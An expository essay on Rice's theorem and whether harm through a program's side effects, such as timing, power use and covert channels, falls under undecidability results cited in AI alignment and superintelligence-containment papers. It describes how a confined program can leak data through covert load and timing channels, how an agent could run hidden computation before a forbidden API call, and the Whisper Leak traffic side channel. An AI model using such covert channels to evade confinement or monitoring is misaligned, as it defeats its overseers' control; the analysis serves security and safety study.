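# Rice's theorem and harm through a program's side effects

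## What Rice's theorem covers and what it leaves out

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. It concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output it returns for which input. No algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether the program's function has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does. This covers much of what people would like to know about software, such as whether a program ever returns a wrong answer.

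The theorem does not apply to how a program gets from input to output. Two programs that compute the same function can differ in running time, energy use, the signals the processor gives off and the wear on the hardware. Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify the safety of an arbitrary AI system, and some of them treat harm as a matter of what the system computes. But a program can also do harm through the side effects of running it. Whether that kind of harm is also undecidable depends on details of the theorem and its proof.

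### Programs, functions and halting

A program is a finite piece of text, so we can list and number all programs. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, number Turing machines, the idealised computers with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape that are the standard mathematical model of computing. They fix an encoding under which every natural number e describes a machine Mₑ, and they write φₑ for the function from numbers to numbers that Mₑ computes. Numbers are enough here because they can also encode lists and texts. The function φₑ is partial, meaning it has a value at x exactly when Mₑ eventually halts on x. Two partial functions are equal when they have values at the same inputs and those values agree. "Computed function" will always mean this partial function.

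Every computable function has infinitely many programs, because a programmer can always add instructions that don't change the result. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) calls this fact by its usual name, the padding lemma. The lemma is trivial, but everything below depends on it.

A property of programs is then the set of numbers belonging to the programs that have it. The property is decidable if a single algorithm halts on every program number and correctly answers yes or no. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts and answers yes for exactly the programs that have the property, though it may run forever on the rest.

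The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input. It is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and answer yes if it halts. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the familiar short proof that it is undecidable. Suppose some procedure did decide halting. Then one could write a program q that takes the text of a program p, uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input, and then loops forever if p would halt, or halts if p would not. If q were run on its own text, it would halt exactly if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure exists.

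Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that related questions are undecidable, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem and the halting problem translate easily into each other.

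### One function, two programs

Insertion sort and merge sort are two standard ways of putting a list of numbers in order. Insertion sort goes through the list and moves each number back to its place among the ones already in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves in order. Both return the same result for any given list, so they compute the same function.

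On 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than about 9,000 on a list of that length. If the list is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and merge sort makes roughly 5,000.

Consider the property "always returns a list of the same length as its input". Both programs have it, and it could not be otherwise: a property that depends only on the computed function holds for both or for neither. Such a property is extensional. In the definition that Dantsin and Wolpert use, a set P of program numbers is extensional if, for all m and n,

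φₘ = φₙ ⇒ (m ∈ P ⇔ n ∈ P).

A competently written merge sort finishes every list of 1,000 numbers within 200,000 steps, but insertion sort does not, since its comparisons alone exceed the limit on a reversed list. The two programs compute the same function, so finishing within this limit is an intensional property. One such pair is enough to show this, even though many other pairs of equivalent programs would not differ in this way.

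Dantsin and Wolpert's examples concern recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of inputs step by step. Running in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) is an intensional property. Robustness to small changes in the input is extensional, because all networks that compute the same function are equally robust.

### The theorem and its proof

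By the modern form of Rice's theorem, every non-trivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do.

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the original theorem, which is a little narrower than the modern version. It represents a program by the set of values the program can return, and the theorem covers properties of those sets. For example, suppose one program sorts its input, and another returns its input if it is already in order and otherwise loops forever. The two programs compute different functions, but both return exactly the ordered lists, so they have the same set. The modern version also covers properties that distinguish them.

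The proof is a reduction: it turns any question about halting into a question about the property, so that an algorithm for the property would also settle halting. Suppose an algorithm D decides some non-trivial extensional property P. Let *loop* be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that *loop* lacks P. (If it has P, use the property "not P" instead. That property is also extensional and non-trivial, and D decides it with the answers swapped.)

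1. Since P is non-trivial, at least one program has it. Choose one and call it b.
2. Take any program a and any input i. The aim is to find out whether a halts on i. Write a new program t, with a, i and b built into its text. On input x, the program t first runs a on i and throws the result away. It then runs b on x and returns whatever b returns.
3. If a halts on i, then t gets past its first stage on every input and returns what b returns, so t and b compute the same function. If a does not halt on i, then t never gets past its first stage, whatever x is, so t and *loop* compute the same function, the one with no values at all.
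4. **Here the proof uses extensionality.** The program b has P and *loop* lacks it. Because P is extensional, t has P if a halts on i, and t lacks P if a does not.
5. Give the text of t to D. The answer yes means that a halts on i, and the answer no means that it does not. Nobody has to run t for this. Writing t down takes a finite time, and D always halts by assumption. The whole procedure therefore decides the halting problem, which is impossible, so D cannot exist.

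For example, let P be "sorts every list correctly" and let b be merge sort. Then t runs an arbitrary computation followed by merge sort. It is a correct sorting program if and only if the computation halts, so a perfect test for sorting programs would also be a perfect test for halting.

If we replace P with the time limit of 200,000 steps, the argument breaks at step 4. Step 3 still holds, because t and merge sort compute the same function whenever a halts on i. But if a takes a million steps to halt, t sorts correctly and misses the limit. The right answer for t is then no, just as it is when a never halts, so we can't use the answer to determine whether a halts. This shows only that this particular proof of undecidability fails for the time limit, not that the time limit is decidable.

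*Programs as Diagrams* (Pavlovic, 2022) gives a version of another proof, which does not use the halting problem. It relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own text. Suppose D decides P, program b has P, and program c lacks it. We can then write a program s that runs D on the text of s. If D answers yes, s then behaves like c, and if D answers no, s behaves like b, so D is wrong about s in both cases. Extensionality plays the same role as before. Program s spends time running D before it starts to imitate b or c, and the proof can ignore that time only because P depends on nothing but the computed function.

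Undecidability is a limit on general methods. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and proofs that merge sort sorts correctly are easy to find. The theorem also allows searching for a bad output. Rice showed that the sets containing a given number k form what would now be called a semi-decidable class. An algorithm can run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and answer yes when k appears. This search will confirm that a program returns k if it does, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that a program never returns k.

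Rice also showed that undecidability doesn't depend on programs that run forever. Even if every program under examination is guaranteed to halt on every input, no algorithm decides a non-trivial property of the set of values it returns. The result still holds if the programs are further restricted to computing primitive recursive functions, which require only loops whose number of repetitions is known when the loop starts.

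### Outside the theorem, decidable or not

Hemaspaandra and Rothe stress in a footnote to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* that the theorem refers to the languages that machines accept (the sets of inputs to which they answer yes) and not to the machines' actions. Their example of an action, now the standard example of a question the theorem does not cover, is whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776. This is decidable because one can simulate the machine on 1776 for up to seven steps and answer no if it halts earlier and yes otherwise. The property is intensional, because adding a few idle steps to the start of a two-step program gives it the property without changing the function it computes.

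The same footnote also considers whether there is some input on which a machine does not halt. Hemaspaandra and Rothe note that this is undecidable but that Rice's theorem does not directly apply to it. That is right for the version about accepted languages, since a machine can fail to accept an input either by halting and rejecting it or by running forever, and the language is the same in both cases. In the version about partial functions, the theorem does apply, because the inputs on which a function is undefined are part of its definition, which makes the property extensional. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what counts as a program's extension.

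Some intensional properties are decidable, such as the number of states in a machine's table, but others are not. Fox proposes the property of having n states and halting on every input as an undecidable example. Fox's proof moves from a separate algorithm for each n to a single algorithm for every n, and that step needs more argument than the paper gives it. The property "has an even number of states and halts on every input" avoids this difficulty. It is intensional because adding an unused state to a machine changes the count but not the function the machine computes. It is also undecidable. If an algorithm could decide it, one could determine whether any machine halts on every input by adding an unused state if the count is odd and then running the algorithm. Halting on every input is a non-trivial extensional property, so Rice's theorem rules out such an algorithm.

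Fox also proves that adding finitely many programs to the set defined by a non-trivial extensional property leaves the set undecidable, even though it is no longer extensional. An algorithm for the enlarged set could be corrected with a finite table of the added programs, and would then decide the original property.

A question that Rice's theorem does not cover stays open until someone settles it by other means. Pavlovic describes two responses to the theorem. One is to give up extensionality and study what is decidable about programs as texts and processes, which leads to the theory of algorithms and their complexity. The other is to give up decidability and study computed functions with methods that do not always finish. Work on running time falls between the two, because some of its questions, like the seven-step one, are decidable, while other theorems extend Rice's argument to whole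 classes of complexity.

### Two meanings of "semantic" and "behaviour"

People often summarise Rice's theorem as saying that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, or every non-trivial semantic property, is undecidable. Whether that is true depends on what "behaviour" and "semantic" mean. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces the theorem as a result about the behaviour of Turing machines, then proves it for index sets, which are the extensional sets of program numbers. Only the statement about index sets is a theorem, because running for at least seven steps on input 1776 is behaviour in the ordinary sense and is decidable.

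Specialists use "semantic" in conflicting ways. For Fox, a semantic trait depends only on the relation between inputs and outputs, and everything else, including running time, is syntactic. This is consistent, but it groups running time with the number of states, even though a reader can count states in the program's text and usually can't tell from it how long the program will take. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, observe that Rice's theorem leaves out several properties of great practical importance: how the computational resources a program uses grow with the size of the input, which relations hold between variables at a given point in the program, and any event during the run that does not affect the output. They define "semantics" broadly enough to include such properties. One of their examples assigns to each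 program both its output and the resources it uses. "Semantic properties are undecidable" is therefore just Rice's theorem in Fox's sense of "semantic", but a stronger claim in theirs, and they prove it only for semantics that meet certain extra conditions.

Both words appear in arguments about AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of partial computable functions, and calls functions inside the set "safe" behaviours and those outside it "unsafe". This is the narrow sense, and it fits the theorem exactly. Under this definition, how a system runs cannot make it unsafe. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of a semantic property. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software make requests of another. This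 property concerns actions, while Rice's theorem concerns returned values, so whether the theorem covers it depends on what counts as output.

### Outputs and side effects

Programmers use "side effect" for anything a piece of code does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or sending a message. An AI agent works almost entirely through side effects in this sense, because it acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software. From here on, "side effect" means only an effect of running a program that is not part of the function it computes. Tool calls, files and messages therefore count as outputs, and the heat and delay of producing them are side effects.

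Counting tool calls as outputs is reasonable because the mathematics allows it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the entire interaction between an agent and its environment as the value of a partial computable function. The function takes a task description and a source of randomness and returns the history of the interaction, which a simulator can compute step by step. Every API request is part of that history, so "only accesses approved APIs" becomes an extensional property.

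The reduction from Rice's proof then works almost unchanged. It uses an agent that first runs an arbitrary computation in an internal simulation, sending nothing out, and then makes a forbidden request. The agent breaks the rule if and only if the computation halts.

*The Relativity of AGI* takes Rice's theorem to apply directly to such histories, but the reduction also needs the assumption that the time an agent spends computing without acting does not affect the history. Suppose the environment cancels the task after ten seconds. A long first stage then changes what happens next, and the new agent no longer has the same history as the agent it was meant to imitate.

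Without such a clock, delay is outside the computed function, as are heat and power use. Two agents that sort a customer's list, one by insertion sort and the other by merge sort, can send the same messages in the same order. But the one using insertion sort may draw far more power, and someone who timed it could learn whether the list was nearly sorted to begin with. Fox excludes such effects from the start by assuming that an intelligent machine acts on the world only on the basis of its program's output.

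Rice's theorem does not cover delay even if we count running time as part of every program's output. Suppose the value of a program is a pair, its answer and the number of steps it took. Every property of running time is then extensional with respect to these pairs. But the general form of the theorem, as Dantsin and Wolpert state it, also requires that every partial computable function be the function of some program under the chosen reading. Pairs of answers and step counts fail this condition, since no program can sort 1,000 numbers and report a true count of one step. The theorem's conclusion fails too, because running for at least seven steps on input 1776 is now a non-trivial extensional property, and we can still decide it by simulating the program for seven steps.

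## The view that harm is a property of what a program computes

Several papers that call AI safety undecidable define harm by outputs alone. Under this definition, a system's safety depends only on the answers, messages and commands it returns for each input, so two programs that compute the same function are equally safe. Harm is then an extensional property, and Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

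### Alignment as a set of functions

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* presents this view in its simplest form, defining an alignment property as a set of partial computable functions. A "universal alignment verifier" would decide for every program whether the function it computes belongs to the set, and Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for any non-trivial set.

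Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, define alignment by judging single outputs. Their judge is a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is an acceptable response to the input. The input can be a sensor reading, and the output can be text or a command that an agent sends to its motors. The judge must reject at least one pair, and it must accept at least one output for every input. A model M is aligned if the judge accepts the pair (i, M(i)) for every input i. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge perfectly captures everything people value. Even then, no algorithm can tell for every model whether the judge would always accept its outputs.

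A judge of outputs has nothing to judge when a model never halts, so the definition of alignment must say whether not halting counts as failure. If it does, an aligned model must halt on every input. Neither alignment nor misalignment is then semi-decidable, because no search can confirm that a program halts on infinitely many inputs, and none can always confirm that it runs forever on one of them. Some misaligned models will therefore escape any amount of testing. If not halting is harmless, a model is aligned as long as it never returns a rejected output. Misalignment is then semi-decidable, because testing enough inputs for long enough will eventually expose any misaligned model. Both definitions are extensional and non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies to both.

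Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) reach the same view in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by defining the machine instead of the harm. Their superintelligent machine has a program R, which takes the state of the world D as input, and the machine acts on the world "as a function of the output of its program". If its actions depend only on the output, then so does any harm they do.

Defining harm by a program's outputs has two advantages. First, a verdict on the program still holds after its code is rewritten, as long as its outputs stay the same. Engineers compile one program for several processors, rename its variables and replace one sorting routine with another, and a safety certificate that lapsed each time would be of little use. Second, outputs cover most of what people fear from AI, since a system that talks someone into a crime or breaks into a power station does so through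 messages and commands.

The greatest advantage of this view is that the result doesn't depend on any particular account of harm. People disagree about whether an insult is a harm, or whether a lie that does some good is one. Rice's theorem requires only that some computable functions count as harmful and others don't, so people can draw the line in different places and harm will still be undecidable.

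### Where the theorem gets misstated

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. In their 2016 wording, the theorem is that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable. They call a property non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples.

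Read literally, this statement of Rice's theorem is false, because some properties of machines, such as the number of states in a machine's table, can be decided. The statement omits the requirement that the property be extensional, meaning that it depends only on what the program computes. The version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) keeps the sentence and puts the passage in its own section, "Deciding Intelligence".

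The slip doesn't affect the four problems that both versions list as consequences of the theorem. These are whether a machine accepts any strings, whether it rejects any, whether it accepts only one, and whether two machines halt on exactly the same inputs. All four concern what a machine returns and where it halts, so the correct theorem covers them. (The last is covered because one machine can be held fixed while the other varies.) The phrase "harm humans", however, doesn't by itself determine whether the property is extensional. The paper's definition of a superintelligent machine does, because under it the machine acts only through its output. The conclusion about harm therefore follows from the correct theorem together with that definition, but the loose wording makes the definition seem unnecessary.

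Fox reads the argument in the same way. Fox agrees that Rice's theorem makes containment undecidable if a contained machine is defined as one that never outputs anything harmful, but rejects that definition because a machine might also leak information while it computes. The main theorem in both versions of the paper is that no algorithm decides whether a program will harm humans. Its proof uses a direct reduction from the halting problem and does not need Rice's theorem.

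Critics of the paper have misstated the theorem too. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers check particular programs and don't need a method that works on all of them. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, despite Rice's theorem. This objection is fair under either wording of the theorem. But the paper describes Rice's theorem as ruling out a procedure for "deciding any property of an arbitrary program". It disputes whether the programs that matter are arbitrary but does not question the words "any property".

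Melo and colleagues likewise credit Alfonseca and colleagues with a result about any non-trivial property. Their own proof is more careful because it includes the missing condition that if two machines accept the same language, either both satisfy the judge or neither does.

The difference matters as soon as someone asks about running time, because the loose version would make even the seven-step question undecidable.

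### Source code, function and run

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* includes a note on scope that correctly limits Rice's theorem to properties determined by a program's input and output, excluding structural properties such as the number of states. The note then counts alignment among the properties the theorem covers: "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code."

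That is a sound answer to anyone who hopes to establish safety by counting states. But the note covers only properties of the function and of the source code. A program also has a run, which is the sequence of steps it takes on a given input, with the time and memory they use. The function doesn't determine the run, since the two sorting programs compute the same function but run differently.

Busy beavers, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss for another purpose, illustrate the difference between properties of a program's source code, the function it computes, and its run. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and, before halting, leaves as many nonblank symbols on it as any machine with the same number of states can. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine with five working states that leaves 4,098 nonblank symbols after 47,176,870 steps. The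 number of states is a property of the source code and, if we treat the final tape as the output, the number of symbols is a property of the function. The number of steps is a property of the run, because a machine with many more states could write the same tape one cell after another and halt far sooner.

Each number gives a question one could ask about an arbitrary machine. One can decide whether a machine has at most five working states by counting them. Whether it halts and leaves at least 4,098 nonblank symbols when it starts on a blank tape is undecidable, because this property is extensional and non-trivial. Whether it halts within 47,176,870 steps when it starts on a blank tape is also a question about what the machine does, in the ordinary sense of the words, but it is decidable because one can run the machine for that many steps.

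"What the system does" can mean the function a program computes or everything that happens when it runs. Almost everyone would agree that safety is about what a system does in the ordinary sense, which includes the run. Rice's theorem applies only to the narrower sense, the function. The scope note switches from the ordinary sense to the narrower one without an argument that harm never comes from the run.

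The paper is free to define alignment as it likes, and the theorem is true of alignment so defined, but the result then has no bearing, either way, on harm that comes from running the program. A safeguard that Melo and colleagues propose illustrates this. The model computes its output and passes it to the judge, and if the judge rejects it, the system returns a harmless dummy output instead. For any model that is certain to halt, the combined system is aligned by construction, and nobody has to analyse the model. But the judge sees the output only after the model has finished. If the model used a week of a data centre's electricity to produce its answer, the filter cannot undo that, and running the judge uses a little more. Melo and colleagues do list the extra running time as a drawback, but they treat it as an inefficiency, and nothing in their definition would let it count against the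 system's alignment.

Source code also matters once a system can rewrite itself. The second half of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* models self-modification as an operator that takes a program's number and returns the number of its successor. It applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety and concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after the next rewrite. But such an operator works on the program's text. If a system rewrites itself by deleting every line after the hundredth, two programs that compute the same function, one of 90 lines and the other of 200, start out equally safe, but only the shorter one is sure to stay safe. Preserving safety is an extensional property if the operator always turns equivalent programs into equivalent successors. Rice's theorem does not apply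 directly to operators that fail this condition, and for some of them the question is easy. If the operator replaces every program that has an even number of states with a known safe program, and every other program with a known unsafe one, an algorithm can answer the question by counting states.

### Counting every effect as an output

A better defence than stipulation is that what counts as an output is a choice. The first section already counts tool calls and messages as part of an agent's computed function. If running time can do harm, it can be counted as an output too, as can memory, power or anything else. Harm of every kind would then be a property of what the program computes, in a wide enough sense of "computes".

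Computer security has used a definition of this kind since the 1970s. A 1975 conference on operating systems accepted Anita Jones and Richard Lipton's paper on information flow, "The Enforcement of Security Policies for Computation". According to Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), they treated a computation as a function and a security policy as a second function that hides part of the input. A protection mechanism is sound if the values the user receives could have come from only the part of the input that the policy doesn't hide. For example, if the policy hides salaries in a staff database, a sound mechanism can return only what someone could work out from the rest of the database.

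If the program takes longer when salaries are higher, a user with a stopwatch learns something about the salaries even if the printed answers reveal nothing. A definition of this kind covers that leak only if "the values the user receives" includes the stopwatch reading as well as the printed answers. The rest of the definition stays the same. This is attractive because one definition works for every channel, and only what the user can observe remains to be specified.

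That specification takes some care, though, as an example of Millen's shows. A machine consists of one switch, and three users can each flip it and see its position. One of them wants to find out whether a second user has flipped it an odd or an even number of times. If the third user's flips are as likely to be odd in number as even, the position of the switch reveals nothing. If the first user also knows how many times the third one flipped it, the position gives the answer exactly, which is one bit of information per observation. In between, suppose the number of flips by everyone but the second user is even with probability q. The most information the switch can pass on per observation is then

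1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits,

which is about 0.53 when q is 0.9. The machine is the same in all these cases, so whether it leaks depends on what the observer knows. Looking back on the work with Jones, Lipton (2019), in *Seeing Is Believing*, wrote that they had "totally missed" the right model, because they looked for a deterministic theory of information flow when the best one had to be about probabilities.

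For an AI system, then, the defence needs a list of the effects to count and a way to calculate each one from the program and its input. Power use and wear also depend on the hardware, so calculating them would require a model of the hardware too. The number of steps is the simplest case because the program and its input determine it completely, so the defence should work there if it works for any effect.

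### A program that returns its own step count

The defence fails even for step counts, as the end of the first section showed: when a program's value is its answer together with its step count, a limit on steps is extensional and non-trivial, and yet decidable. Rice's proof must therefore break somewhere for such pairs. To find the place, let Tₑ(x) be the number of steps that machine Mₑ takes to halt on input x, with no value if it never halts. Write the widened function of program e as

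ψₑ(x) = (φₑ(x), Tₑ(x)),

and let Q be the property of halting within at most seven steps on input 0. One can decide Q by running the program on input 0 for seven steps.

Rice's proof starts from a program b that has the property. It takes an arbitrary program a and input i and builds a program t that first runs a on i and then behaves like b. Suppose b halts after one step and returns its input unchanged, so that ψ_b(x) = (x, 1).

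Suppose a halts on i after a million steps. According to step 3 of the original proof, t and b then compute the same function. In the ordinary sense they do, because both return x, but their widened functions differ, because the second entry is 1 for b and more than a million for t. So step 3 is false, and step 4 can't use extensionality to carry the property from b to t. The program t lacks Q whether a runs forever or halts after a million steps, so a test for Q can't tell the two cases apart. Choosing a different b won't help, because any b that has Q must finish within seven steps on input 0, and t can't finish before a does.

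With ordinary functions, the proof fails at step 4 for a time limit on sorting. Widening the output makes the time limit extensional, but it also makes t and b inequivalent, so the proof fails at step 3 instead.

The proof by self-reference, which Melo and colleagues also give, fails as well. Its adversarial program defeats a verifier of outputs because it can compute the verifier's prediction first and then return something that contradicts it. This does not work against the verifier for Q, which simulates a program for seven steps. When the adversary runs that verifier on its own text, the verifier predicts that the adversary will take more than seven steps. The adversary could falsify this only by finishing within seven steps, but computing the prediction has already taken more than that, so the prediction is correct.

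The same argument applies to measures other than step count. Fox sets out two axioms, adapted from Manuel Blum's 1967 work, that any reasonable measure of a computation's complexity should satisfy. The complexity has a value exactly when the computation halts, and an algorithm can decide, for any program, input and number n, whether the complexity is exactly n. Memory use satisfies both axioms if we leave it undefined for computations that never halt. For any such measure, let c be the complexity of some program that halts on input 0. The property of having complexity at most c on input 0 is non-trivial, because that program has it and a program that runs forever lacks it. An algorithm can decide this property by checking each number from 0 to c. So every such measure provides a counterexample to a widened Rice's theorem.

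### Which effects can join the output

Rice's proof still works when tool calls count as outputs, because an agent can run a long internal simulation without sending a message. The simulation always takes many steps, however, so the proof does not carry over when the step count is part of the output. In general, one can add an effect to the output and keep the proof if a program can run a hidden computation without changing that effect. Messages meet this condition when nothing in the environment depends on their timing.

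This makes the view defensible for harm through effects that a program can delay until a given point in its run. The defense doesn't cover the effects of the hidden computation itself, which were the reason for widening what counts as output.

Some questions about step counts are undecidable even though the proof fails for step counts. One example is whether a program halts on input 0 after an even number of steps. Given any program a and input i, one can write a program that simulates a on i, performs one idle step after each real one, and adds a last idle step if the total would otherwise be odd. This program has the property if and only if a halts on i, so an algorithm that decides the property would also decide the halting problem. "At most seven steps" and "an even number of steps" are both non-trivial properties of the same widened function, but only the first is decidable. Other theorems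 supply the further conditions that determine whether undecidability carries over to a property of the run.

Adding a condition on how a program runs to the definition of safety does not necessarily make safety decidable either. Fox observes that if even one item on a list of desired traits is intensional, the whole list may escape Rice's theorem and may be decidable. Suppose a safe program must return an acceptable output on every input, within a generous time limit that grows with the input's length. This property is intensional because of the time limit. But one can write a program that spends most of its allowed time on each input simulating a program a on a fixed input i. If a is still running when the time is nearly up, the program returns an acceptable output, and if a has halted, it returns a harmful one. (On inputs too short to leave time for any simulation, it returns an acceptable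 output at once.) The program always keeps to the limit, and longer inputs give it more time to simulate, so it is safe if and only if a never halts on i. No algorithm can decide that for every a and i, so harm through outputs remains undecidable even when programs must keep to a time limit.

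## The view that running a program can itself do harm

A program can give an acceptable answer to every input and still do harm while computing those answers. Its running time can reveal a secret. It can also run up someone else's bill, corrupt another program's data or strain the power supply. People who argue this way can accept Rice's theorem in full, but they reject definitions like the one in the previous section, under which only outputs can be harmful.

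### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Security researchers have worked with this idea for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program but doesn't want the program's owner to see it. Lampson noted that the program can injure the customer by returning wrong results, which leave evidence, or by leaking the data to its owner, which generally leaves no sign that anything went wrong.

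Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and sorted them into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as files. Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to get, such as the bill, but a program can hide other data in the amount it charges. Covert channels are effects that were not meant to carry information.

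Lampson's example of a covert channel is a program's effect on the load of the computer it runs on. The program can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes how fast everything else on the machine runs. If the program's owner is running a second program at the same time, that program can time its own work and detect the pattern. Other users' work also affects the machine's speed, so the signal is noisy. But codes from information theory can send a message reliably through a noisy channel, and Lampson pointed out that they work however small the program's effect on the system is, provided it is not zero.

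Leaking data this way is slow. Suppose the second program takes one reading a second and gets it right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The formula for Millen's switch, with q = 0.6, gives a limit of about 0.03 bits per reading. At that rate, a sixteen-digit card number, which contains about 53 bits, could still get out in roughly half an hour.

Files and messages count as outputs here, so Lampson's storage channels are part of the function a program computes. The bill is also part of it, but the program's effect on the system's load is not. Two programs can return exactly the same results, files and bill even if one runs at a steady pace and the other encodes the customer's data by varying its speed.

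Under Lampson's remedy, the customer decides in advance what may go into each channel, and the operating system enforces those limits, for instance by slowing the program down or adding needless disk accesses. Lampson stressed that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. Rice's theorem is no obstacle to such a constraint, because nobody has to analyse the program or decide anything about its function.

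The remedy requires a complete list of channels. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his own examples only as the full range of possibilities he could think of. His doubt concerns the ways a real computer affects its surroundings, not undecidability, and a theorem about programs doesn't supply a list of those ways. The doubt also counts against the defence in the previous section that treats every effect as an output, because that defence needs the same list.

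### The same-function test

Suppose a program does harm when it runs on a certain machine in certain surroundings. If another program computes the same function but would not do that harm under the same conditions, the harm depends on more than what the program computes. Such a harm is intensional, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly.

The comparison has to use the same machine because two computers can use different amounts of electricity to run the same program.

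Harm that comes from time or energy passes the test almost too easily. By the padding lemma, anyone can add a year of pointless calculation to merge sort without changing its results. If a program is slow on particular inputs but halts on them, a programmer can also write an equivalent program that quickly looks up those answers in a table, though somebody has to run the slow program once to fill the table. So the test shows whether Rice's theorem applies, but not whether a harmless equivalent is practical or whether anyone could recognise one. Those questions, and whether the harm is real, have to be checked case by case.

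The cases below all concern effects on the world outside the computation, and leave aside the possibility of suffering inside it.

### What timing gives away

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that secret keys can leak through a program's running time. RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two widely used methods of public-key cryptography, raise a number to a secret power. The textbook procedure goes through the binary digits of the exponent, squaring the result so far at each digit after the first and multiplying once more if that digit is 1. An exponent of 10000001 takes seven squarings and one extra multiplication, while 11111111 takes seven of each. An attacker who times many such calculations on different numbers can work out the digits one after another.

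If a program performs the extra multiplication at every digit and discards the result where the digit is 0, it returns the same numbers but no longer reveals how many digits are 1. The leak is therefore intensional, meaning that it depends on how the program computes its output. Cryptographers now write constant-time programs, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret data. They can prove that a program has this form, although some processors leak even when running such programs.

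Chatbots have a similar problem. They produce answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most services send the tokens to the user as they appear. Encryption hides the text in each packet but not the packet's length or arrival time. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café network, could use packet lengths and timing to tell what a conversation was about.

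The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to a chatbot 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained classifiers to detect the sensitive topic from that traffic, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out of training. They repeated this for 28 models from the main providers.

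Their measure combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and they put random guessing at about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well an eavesdropper could find conversations on a target topic if only one in 10,000 were about it. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. The projection comes from a much smaller and more balanced test set, and they advise caution in interpreting it. The leak itself has been demonstrated, but they only infer the risk that someone could use it to identify dissidents or patients.

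How much of the leak is a side effect depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the text of the answer, both the timing and the way the text is split into packets are side effects. If the output is the sequence of messages sent, packet lengths are part of it and only the timing is a side effect. The choice matters because packet lengths reveal far more than timing for most of the models. For Mistral Large, a classifier given only lengths scored 100%, while the best one given only timing scored 64.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sends many tokens at a time, was an exception, with 83.4% for timing and 78.5% for lengths. Timing alone leaks the topic for some models, but no classifier scored above 85.4% with it, so the near-perfect scores depend on packet lengths.

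On the first reading, the leak clearly passes the same-function test. A chatbot could finish its answer, pad it to a standard length and send it after a standard delay. The user would get the same text, and the eavesdropper would learn almost nothing. But people like to see an answer appear as it is written, so McDonald and Bar Or tried less disruptive measures. With GPT-4o mini, sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, random padding from 97.5% to 92.9%, and fake packets from 98.1% to 93.3%. Batches of five or more worked much better for most of the other models they tried. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft added defences between August and October 2025, after the measurements.

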